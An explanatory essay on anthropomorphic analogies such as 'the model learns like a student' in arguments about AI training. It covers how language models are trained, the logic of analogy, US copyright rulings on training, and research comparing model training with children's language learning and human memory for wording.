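# Anthropomorphic analogies in arguments about what neural networks store and know

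## What a trained model is, and how an argument from analogy works

"The model has read the book, as a student would" is an anthropomorphic analogy because it describes an artificial neural network, a mathematical model that runs on a computer, in terms of a human being. Most people already believe that a student who has read a book can discuss it, owes the author nothing extra for having read it, and probably cannot recite it. Someone who accepts the comparison is likely to apply one or more of these beliefs to the model without arguing for them.

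Speakers sometimes state the conclusion of the analogy explicitly. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026), a study of the language of copyright disputes, quotes a July 2025 speech by Donald Trump. He said that a person learns something by reading an article, and concluded that "we have to allow AI" the same knowledge without a contract for every text. A month earlier, a US federal judge had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren.

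Opponents make their own comparisons, which tend to be mechanical. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators called the models collage tools that hold compressed copies of pictures. Critics of that description answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which suggests lawful study rather than copying. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which describes this exchange, lists 55 analogies for AI from expert, policy and public debate, including a brain, a parrot, an alien and a blurry JPEG of the web.

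### How a language model works

In machine learning, a model turns an input into an output. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine which output each input produces. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model with a single weight. The model takes a temperature in New York and returns "above" or "below" average. Its weight is the city's average temperature, and training it means collecting past readings and calculating that average. Nobody can recover an individual reading from the average of ten thousand, but if the model was trained on only one reading, its weight is that reading. Today's neural networks can have billions of weights or more, and it is much harder to determine how much of their training data someone could recover from them.

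A large language model, the kind inside ChatGPT and Claude, applies the same idea to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. "The cat sat on the mat" has six tokens if every word counts as one. A rarer word such as "serendipity" may be split into two, "seren" and "dipity". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

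Training starts from random weights, so the first probabilities are worthless. A training program then feeds in text from the training data and compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The size of the error is the loss. For a language model the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With invented figures for the input "The cat sat on the", and logarithms to base 2, two moments in training might look like this:

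| Next token | Probability early in training | Probability later |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| sofa | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| all other tokens together | 0.725 | 0.20 |
| **Loss if the text continues with "mat"** | **3** | **1** |

The program gets from the first column to the second by working backwards through the layers of the network and slightly adjusting the weights to make the correct token more likely. It then repeats this with the next batch of text. The common method, stochastic gradient descent, uses batches of dozens to hundreds of examples. Cooper and colleagues describe the result as "echoes" of the training examples in the weights.

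Training has both an objective and a goal, which people ordinarily conflate. The objective is the mathematical function that training improves. For a language model, it rewards correctly predicting the next token of the training text. The goal is what the developer wants, which is good performance on text that was not in the training data, or generalization. No one can write that goal directly as a formula. People who call training "copying" are describing the objective, while those who call it "learning to write" are describing the goal.

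After training, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, although a developer can train it further and obtain new ones. The weights are not organized like a filing system. An engineer can point to the ones and zeros on a disk that make up a given text file, but Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that the people who build a model typically cannot do the same for information in the model, and do not know precisely what it retains or where.

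A decoding rule turns these probabilities into text by picking one token at a time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so with the later figures above it gives "mat" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives "mat" in about half of all runs and "sofa" in about one in ten. The chosen token is then added to the input, and the computation runs again for the next one. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question without any change in its weights. This is only superficially like a person giving two answers, who may have changed their mind.

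Most users interact with a model through a system, a product that puts an interface around the model and often adds filters and a search tool. Smit likens the model to an engine and the system to the whole car. This difference affects what a chatbot's output can prove about the model. A filter can block a passage to which the model gives a very high probability, so a chatbot's failure to produce the passage does not show that the weights lack it. Conversely, if the system fetches a web page and places its text in the input, a chatbot can quote the page accurately even if the model was never trained on it.

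### From a likeness to a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form that all arguments from analogy share. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The premises give the conclusion some support but never guarantee it. The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogy* (2025) that analogies "invite projection of inferences", and people can draw these inferences without noticing that they have made an argument.

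Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, laid these arguments out in two columns in 1966. In her format the student comparison looks like this:

| | Source: a student | Target: a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Reads the text of a book | Training adjusts the weights on the text of a book |
| Known similarity | Later writes new text on the subject | Later generates new text on the subject |
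| Inferred similarity | Needs no permission from the author to read | Developer needs no permission from the author to train |

Hesse called the similarities across a row horizontal relations and the connections down a column vertical relations. More horizontal similarities do not necessarily make an argument stronger, contrary to much of the older advice on analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody infers from this that congruent line segments do too.

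Hesse therefore required that, within the source, the known similarities be causally connected to the inferred one. She also ruled out analogies in which the source and target differ in an essential respect. On her account, physicists' analogy between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause connecting it to the other twelve. Which differences are essential also depends on the argument. A box and a rectangle differ in ways that matter a great deal to geometry, but a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of any rectangle with a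 given perimeter can sensibly guess that the cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps weaker versions of both conditions. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared properties and the further one, and no critical difference in the target that would break that connection.

Courts reason in this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee the harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse, since the many differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer did not matter for this purpose. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because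 he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

The cases suggest a test with three steps. The first is to name the conclusion someone wants to draw, the second is to find the relevant property, meaning the shared property on which that conclusion depends, and the third is to check whether the target has it. For the ginger beer, the relevant property was harm that the maker could foresee and the user could not guard against by inspection. The lift case had this property, but the crane case did not.

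Applied to the student, the test shows that a single comparison can be good for one purpose and bad for another:

- "The model can answer questions about the plot" depends on whether the book had a lasting effect on later output. Questions about the plot, put to the model without search, would be a start on checking that.
- "The model cannot recite the book" depends on how poorly people retain exact wording. That limit need not hold for a machine, and researchers have measured models that reproduce long passages almost word for word.
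- "The developer owes the author nothing" depends on why the law leaves readers alone, which someone has to settle before any fact about weights can help.

Asking whether a model is "really" like a student is therefore of little use. The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that any general rule justifies inference by analogy. He argues that each case depends on particular facts about its subject. Even a good analogy may establish only that an idea is worth testing, and Franklin followed his list of twelve properties with a call for an experiment.

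### Words with two meanings

Machine learning makes the test harder to apply because its technical vocabulary consists largely of everyday words. At the 2023 workshop that Cooper and colleagues report on, computer scientists used "pre-training" for an early phase of training, while legal scholars took it to mean preparing the data before training began. Asking clears up that kind of confusion. "Learn" and "memorize" cause more trouble because people assume they already know what the words mean and are less likely to ask. Practitioners give both words technical definitions that bear little resemblance to what happens when a person learns or memorizes something.

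"Memorization" is the clearest case of a word whose technical and everyday meanings differ. In the technical sense, a model has memorized a sequence when it gives that specific sequence an unusually high probability because it was in the training data. This definition doesn't require any intention to remember, and it excludes some things that people commonly call memorizing. For example, an image generator that imitates a painter's style has not memorized anything in the technical sense just by doing so. "Compression" also has two meanings. An information theorist means a compact representation that supports accurate prediction, while most computer users think of a zip file from which the original can be recovered.

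Lemley and Cooper call this "metaphorical-technical double duty" and warn of two errors. One is to hear "memorized" and picture a student studying for an exam. The other is to dismiss the finding as a fallacy because a machine is not a student, though the measured probability would be the same under any other name. They add that lawyers should recognize the problem, since "copy" and "fair use" also mislead people who take them in their ordinary sense. A statement such as "the model memorized the novel" may report a measurement rather than draw an analogy, and a listener has to find out which before testing the claim.

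Smit describes a further problem with comparing a model to a brain. A metaphor normally explains something obscure through something familiar, as when a car is used to explain the system, but few lawyers are familiar with neurons and synapses, and even neuroscientists understand the brain only in part. Earlier generations compared the brain to the telegraph and the telephone. People now describe neural networks as brains and brains as computers, although nobody can open a PDF file in their head. This invites circular reasoning. If someone pictures human memory as computer storage, and then argues that a model must store books because it is like a brain, their idea of storage came from computers to begin with. Smit concedes that some people believe the brain is literally a computer, and that for them much of this is not a metaphor.

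### Whether the comparisons change what people think

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that the models have mental capacities such as remembering or having intentions. A second study with 604 people gave the same result.

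In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect of anthropomorphic wording on opinions about AI. Their 815 US participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages on the subject. Most read texts that differed only in wording. One version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other described "the mechanisms behind them". The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and the overall effect on society. Across the two technologies in the texts, results on twelve of thirteen measures favored the hypothesis of no effect, and the last was inconclusive. A separate group became markedly more negative about AI's effect on society after reading articles on catastrophic risk, so one sitting could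 change opinions when the content was alarming. The experiment could not rule out small effects or effects that build up over years.

The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues changed the whole role that the videos gave the machine and asked what capacities it has. Hou and colleagues changed the phrasing but kept the substance constant, and asked mostly about consequences and policy. An extended comparison may well change beliefs that an occasional "thinks" or "learns" does not.

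The effect of wording may also depend on the audience. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about a chatbot whose dangerous medical advice put people in hospital. One version made the chatbot the agent, which "tried" to help and "made an error"; the other treated it as a company's instrument. The average ratings of the chatbot's responsibility were nearly identical for the two versions, about 50 and 49 on a scale that ran to 100. The agent wording raised the ratings only among students with little experience of AI.

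## The legal argument that a model learns as a person learns

Judges in the United States have both adopted and rejected the comparison with a student, in lawsuits that authors and publishers brought against AI companies for training on their work without permission. In steps, the argument for the companies runs:

1. People may learn from books without a license for the learning.
2. Training a model on books is learning.
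3. So a developer may train a model on books without a license.

The first step needs the words "for the learning" because readers generally pay for a book, or borrow one that somebody else paid for, but pay nothing further for what they learn from it. In the second step, "learning" has two possible meanings. If it means adjusting weights to reduce a loss, training is learning by definition, but the first step was about people reading. The conclusion follows only if training shares the property that makes human learning free, and one has to find that property in the law before looking for it in the model.

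### Why readers need no license

US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to do certain things with their work, mainly to copy it, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. Reading is not one of them, so someone who reads a novel needs no exception from copyright.

Training does involve a reserved act, because a developer has to copy the text onto its own computers before any weight changes, and it usually makes more copies while cleaning the text and splitting it into tokens. The developer then needs a defense, which in the US is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the author's consent. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, a use is "transformative" if it has a further purpose or a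 different character from the original. A parody of a song is the standard example.

A developer therefore does not automatically have the same freedom as a reader. Anyone who relies on the comparison must use it to argue for fair use, by showing either that training has an acceptable purpose or that its effect on the market is harmless. Judge William Alsup used it to support both points.

### Two rulings in one week

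In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. He held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

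The ruling first presents the human comparison as the authors' argument. They said that training Claude was like training a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to refuse it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote. People may have to pay to get a book, but he considered it unthinkable to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

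The authors also argued that the models had memorized their books and held compressed copies of them. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, but it did not change the result. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and the public. Alsup again reasoned from a human case, saying that a person who memorized the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not violate copyright. He added that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text.

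That example is persuasive about what a person may remember. It has little bearing on the copies on Anthropic's servers, since the imagined reader made none. Whether the weights are themselves copies is a separate legal dispute.

Alsup returned to the comparison when he considered the market. The authors feared that Claude would help people produce large numbers of rival books. He answered that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to "an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright exists to encourage original writing, not to protect authors from competition.

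Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called this an "inapt analogy" in his ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He said that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity they would otherwise take. He regarded market effect as the most important of the four factors and thought Alsup had brushed it aside.

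Chhabria's concern is known as market dilution. If machine-written romances or spy novels fill the market, human authors in those genres may sell fewer books, even if none of the machine-written books copies a sentence from theirs. He expected the effect to vary by kind of work. It might hardly affect famous novelists but might prevent a newcomer from finding enough readers to keep writing.

He nevertheless found Meta's training highly transformative, because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. This reasoning does not depend on any likeness between a model and a reader. He noted that a model takes in text by predicting words and correcting its errors an enormous number of times, which is not how a person reads a book. Meta won the case because the authors had offered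 almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges disagreed about which property of schoolchildren matters. Alsup focused on their later writing, which copies no protected expression. A model's output can also copy none, and then the quantity of output is irrelevant because each work is lawful. Chhabria started from the wording of the fourth factor, which concerns the effect of the use on the market for the copied work. Teaching schoolchildren barely affects sales of the books they learn from, but in his view training a language model may well harm those sales substantially.

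### The comparison in the authors' hands

Law professors who supported the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* accepted the comparison between training and human education and used it against Meta. One of the main purposes of books is to educate readers, including future writers. The professors argued that if training a model resembles educating a writer, it serves the same purpose as the books, and a use with the same purpose is not transformative. They added that human learning from books has never by itself been fair use, so a resemblance to it could not excuse training.

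The case law gives them some support. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court in New York considered a chemical engineer at the oil company Texaco who kept photocopies of eight journal articles for his research. Although he was free to read the journals and learn from them, the court held that copying the articles was not fair use, partly because publishers had set up a way to buy licenses for photocopies.

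So the more closely a developer likens training to reading, the harder it is to argue that training has a different purpose from a reader's. Emphasizing the differences helps that argument but makes a reader's freedom less relevant to training. Chhabria avoided this difficulty by basing his finding on the difference between training and reading.

Developers can partly answer the objection that students must buy their textbooks, because a company that buys every book it trains on has paid what a reader pays. Anthropic bought the books it scanned but pirated others, and Alsup drew roughly that distinction. This answer does not address the further copies that a company makes during training.

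### If training infringes, does reading?

In a study of metaphors in copyright disputes, Smit identifies a bolder version of the argument and calls it a "reverse reductio". According to this argument, training is like reading, so if training on a book infringed its copyright, reading the book would too. That would be absurd, so training cannot infringe. Alsup's remark that it would be unthinkable to charge people for remembering a book has much the same form.

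The argument depends on training and reading being alike in every way that matters to copyright, and they differ in one. The US statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, so that someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A file on a server meets this definition. A reader's memory has never counted as a copy, and a person can read a whole library book without making one. A court can therefore hold that a developer infringed by making the files, and the ruling would not make reading an infringement.

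A defender of the argument may answer that computers cannot read without copying, so the files are incidental to how computers work and should not decide the case. American courts have sometimes excused copying that was only a step toward something else, but they did so under fair use, after considering the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. A defender who relies on that reasoning has to argue the usual four fair use factors and can no longer rest on the charge of absurdity.

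The argument does succeed against an author's narrower complaint that a model has absorbed facts, ideas or a general style. Copyright leaves those free for everyone to use, and a rule against absorbing them would also prohibit what every well-read novelist does.

Even if the analogy with people were complete, it would not protect everything that a model produces. In 1976 a US court held George Harrison liable because "My Sweet Lord" had the same melody as an earlier hit, "He's So Fine". The judge accepted that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. People are free to learn from a song, but they are still responsible if they reproduce it, even unknowingly.

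### What the US government has said

Three parts of the US government have taken differing positions on the comparison between AI training and human learning. The Copyright Office rejected it in a May 2025 report on AI training. It first objected that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student may not copy all the books in a library to get an education, and the Office saw no reason to give a computer more latitude. It also objected that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personality and experience, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

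The Office expected that training a general-purpose model on large and varied data would often be transformative, and that whether the training was lawful would depend on the works, how the developer obtained them and the controls on output. It also endorsed the theory of market dilution.

Only the second objection depends on how people and models differ. But in that objection, the Office compared the perfect copies in the training files with the imperfect impressions in a reader's head. It would be fairer to compare human memory with the weights, which may store much or little of any given book.

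Donald Trump took the opposite view in the July 2025 speech that Smit quotes. He compared AI to a person who reads an article, but he also argued that developers could not feasibly pay for every text used in a successful AI program, and that China was not doing so. This second argument does not depend on whether training resembles reading. He also said that AI may not copy or plagiarize an article, which people may not do either.

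The Justice Department made the administration's case in the lawsuits against OpenAI on September 1, 2026, by filing a statement of interest, which lets the government argue in a case to which it is not a party. The law professor Matthew Sag reports in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the department called training highly transformative and asked the court to separate training from any infringing text that a model might later produce. The department also rejected market dilution as a relevant harm and warned that a broad licensing requirement would threaten innovation, competition and national security.

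The statement says that OpenAI's models use texts "to learn and act on statistical patterns in written text". This is the technical sense of "learn", and the legal argument around it relies on a contrast with people. The department wrote that articles exist to entertain or educate readers, while OpenAI copied them to build an interactive model. Because of the word "learn", a reader could easily mistake this for the student analogy, but the argument depends on training being different from what students do.

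### The word "learn" in the OpenAI litigation

*In re OpenAI*, the case in which the department intervened, is now the largest test of these arguments. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen such cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

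The two sides asked for summary judgment in September 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft argue their models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them. The publishers describe the same activity as unlicensed copying that yields competing products. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can copy an article onto its servers for a model to learn from, and the model may then retain little or much of it.

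On November 6, Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. Orders earlier in the year had narrowed some of the claims, but as of November 11 he had not ruled on fair use.

Some of OpenAI's supporters avoid comparing models to human readers. On October 30 the company published extracts from 20 filings that supported its position. Rijo notes that in one of them the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that works in training are "not copied to be consumed or distributed; they are analyzed". This argument depends on the model being more like a laboratory instrument than a student, since a student does consume a book.

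Sag has developed the legal theory behind this position for more than fifteen years. His filing, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), formally supports neither party, although one of OpenAI's 20 extracts comes from it. He argues that technical copying does not replace the original if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair use unless it causes significant market harm of another kind. He cites rulings that allowed Google to scan whole libraries for a searchable index and allowed a plagiarism detector to store students' essays. The copying was acceptable largely because no person read the copies in place of the books or essays, and nobody had to show that the software learned as people do.

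If that theory is right, the defense does not need the human comparison, and facts about output matter more. Sag argues that a court should judge whether training is transformative by what a model produces under realistic conditions. A model that often gave its users long passages from newspapers would be communicating the authors' expression after all, and how often ChatGPT does this has to be measured.

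The publishers' allies dispute the word "transformative" more than the word "learn". In its brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that training is not transformative and that the case would not be settled even if it were. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which concerned a magazine license for Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that the portrait's new style and meaning did not outweigh the purpose it shared with the photograph, which was to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. The Alliance also says that robust markets for training licenses already exist and that judges should count the use of pirated sources heavily against a developer.

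The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. The comparison with learning cannot help OpenAI defend the fetching, because it does not change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing from the page in the technical sense.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

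A month before Sag and the Wikimedia Foundation submitted their briefs, a federal appeals court issued the first US appellate ruling on copyright and AI training. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The memos' writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by its editors.

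On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use. In a footnote defining machine learning, the opinion, by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), describes a program as analyzing examples of inputs and outputs and "effectively learning to recognize patterns". The court did not infer from this that Ross was as free as a human learner.

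The court based its decision on the purpose of the training. Ross pointed out that its customers saw only passages from public court opinions, not headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court accepted that training was an intermediate step, which "arguably" made the use slightly different, but judged the use "minimally transformative at best". Westlaw used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same.

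Ross also could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions, which were free of copyright, but it chose the headnotes because they were easier. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's response: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

People did the copying in this case, which illustrates a limit of the human comparison that the litigation over language models tends to obscure. The memo writers were free to study headnotes and to write about the law they learned from them. But for 2,243 headnotes, the trial judge found the memo questions so close to Westlaw's wording, and so far from the wording of the opinions, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

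The ruling's reach is uncertain. Ross's engine generated no text, and according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. The decision does not bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit. The publishers can still cite it against the claim that training changes the purpose of copying merely because customers use a model rather than the copy itself. OpenAI can answer that Ross built a substitute for Westlaw, while ChatGPT does many things a newspaper does not.

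### Which disputes depend on how models work

Better knowledge of neural networks would settle less of this dispute than either side's language suggests. Alsup and Chhabria would still have disagreed about the comparison with schoolchildren even if they had fully agreed about what the weights contain. Alsup found the training to be fair use even though he assumed that the models had memorized the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria thought that authors in such cases would often win, despite evidence that Llama could reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

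Some of the disputed questions depend on the technology. Whether a model can reproduce a book, and how often a system does so in ordinary use, matter for claims about infringing output and for Sag's theory, which assumes that training does not result in the public reading the authors' words. The Copyright Office's remark that people retain only imperfect impressions also raises the factual question of how training differs from human memory.

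To assess market effect, a court needs sales figures for each genre, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to supply. Measuring how fast a model writes can show that it could produce a million romances, but not whether anyone would buy them instead of human ones. Licensing is also an economic matter. The Copyright Alliance points to existing deals, while Sag answers that they cover a tiny fraction of the text that the best models need and that no market could support licensing trillions of tokens.

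The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of copyright. The law did not restrict reading at a time when all readers were human, and nobody had to decide whether this was because of the nature of reading or because one reader could do so little with it. The Copyright Office quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that the exclusive rights were built around human limitations and that training exceeds those limitations. If he is right, a model's speed and scale are reasons to treat it differently from a student, however similar the learning. If reading is unrestricted because facts, ideas and style belong to everyone, speed and scale give an author no new claim to them.

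## How training compares with human learning and memory

Researchers can measure how similar model training and human learning are only one property at a time, and a model may closely match a person in one property but differ enormously in another. The easiest property to measure is the amount of text each learns from.

### The amount of text

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. By college age the average is about 350 million, according to earlier research cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about 25 trillion words, at the rate of 1.3 tokens per word used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

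| Human learner | Words so far | Words in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 12, low estimate | 24 million | about 1,000,000 |
| Child of 12, high estimate | 84 million | about 300,000 |
| Student of college age | 350 million | about 70,000 |

At 7 million words a year, a child would need 3.6 million years to hear as much.

The ratio is arithmetically correct but compares unlike things. The trained model can write software and discuss tax law in several languages, which no 12-year-old can do, so this extra knowledge accounts for some of the extra text. The child also gets much more than words. It sees the dog that its mother is pointing at, and it gets an answer when it speaks. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and measure what it learns.

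The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits how much text language models train on. Entrants to its two main tracks use fewer than 100 million or fewer than 10 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 0.5. The best results reviewed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) were 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual people score about 0.9. Several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after encountering about 50 million words.

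Unlike children, most of the models also went through their text between 3 and 10 times, so a model with a 100-million-word corpus may have processed a billion words. The organizers argued at first that people can also go back to their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this assumption. Since 2025, the organizers have capped the number of passes at ten.

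The trillions of words used in commercial training seem to make rather little difference on BLiMP, a test of grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, although they fell short of that model on a broader test of language understanding. But on a harder test, of the rarer constructions that linguists argue about, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65, and it was barely better than chance at forming questions. Some linguists and philosophers have said that language models refute Noam Chomsky's claim that children need innate, language-specific constraints to learn grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on child-sized data do not support that argument, though they do not prove Chomsky right either.

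Text meant for children gives these models no consistent advantage. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP scores as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), the leading entry in the 2026 multilingual track, moved further from what children hear. It used a large language model to summarize the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, which contributed to an 11-point gain over its baseline. These results only suggest a difference between the models and children, because linguists disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them.

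There is stronger evidence that children get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analyzed parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In his model, each word is a bucket, hearing the word adds a drop, and the child starts to say it when the bucket is full. The odds that a child says a given word then grow in proportion to age raised to some power. A power of 1 means the drops stay the same size. Frank's estimates of the power for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 between 20 and 22 months, compared with 1.1 if the drops stayed the same size.

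For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the figure was around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler can learn "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. The models showed no similar improvement. Frank suggests that children may improve because their brains mature or because they use known words to work out new ones. His evidence is the fit of a statistical model, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

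### What one experience changes

Suppose a training batch contains "The cat sat on the mat" and one of the model's weights is 0.300. The training program calculates how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope, or gradient, is 2. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight, which becomes 0.280. It adjusts the other weights at the same time, each by its own slope, and calculates all the slopes from the same error in the output.

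Neuroscientists have a less complete account of how a brain stores an experience. They agree that synapses, the connections between neurons, grow stronger or weaker. The traditional explanation is Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on either side of it are repeatedly active together. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* contrasts this local process with backpropagation, the backward calculation of the slopes in a neural network, which coordinates changes across the whole network to reduce one distant error.

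Standard Hebbian learning works over milliseconds and needs repetition, so it is a poor explanation for remembering something that happened once. A more recently discovered process fits better. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* describes how some synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can change within a single trial and over seconds. Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity*, call this a one-shot learning rule and show mathematically that it could support a large store of separate memories.

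Human learning differs from a model's training, but perhaps not completely. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presents a biologically plausible circuit that approximates gradient descent, so brains might use a similar learning rule alongside faster ones. Neuroscience has not established that training is "the same process" as human learning, or that the two have nothing in common.

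### Memory for exact wording

Good evidence supports the US Copyright Office's remark that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read. *Time-driven effects on processing grammatical agreement* describes a classic experiment by Jacqueline Sachs in which people read a sentence and then judged whether a second one was identical. After four seconds they no longer noticed a changed word or word order, but they still noticed changes of meaning after 80 seconds.

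Later studies found that wording lasts somewhat longer in natural settings. *Asymmetry in the retention of content and surface linguistic information during reading* cites evidence that students could tell the exact sentences of a lecture from paraphrases. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) asked 41 students to read a 3,772-word book chapter and judge how well it taught its subject, then gave them an unexpected memory test. They saw two versions of each page, one with a minor word replaced by a synonym, and chose the one they had read. After correcting for lucky guesses, he found that they remembered 20.9% of the tested words immediately and 7.3% a week later.

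Guessing gets half the answers right, so 20.9% remembered means choosing correctly about 60% of the time. The result after a week was only just distinguishable from chance. The students also only had to recognize a word, which is far easier than reciting a page. When people repeat a sentence they have just heard, they manage about 16 words, according to *Language repetition and short-term memory*. Kuhbandner mentions a rare exception, Kim Peek, who read a 656-page thriller in under an hour and a half and could quote several passages from it four months later.

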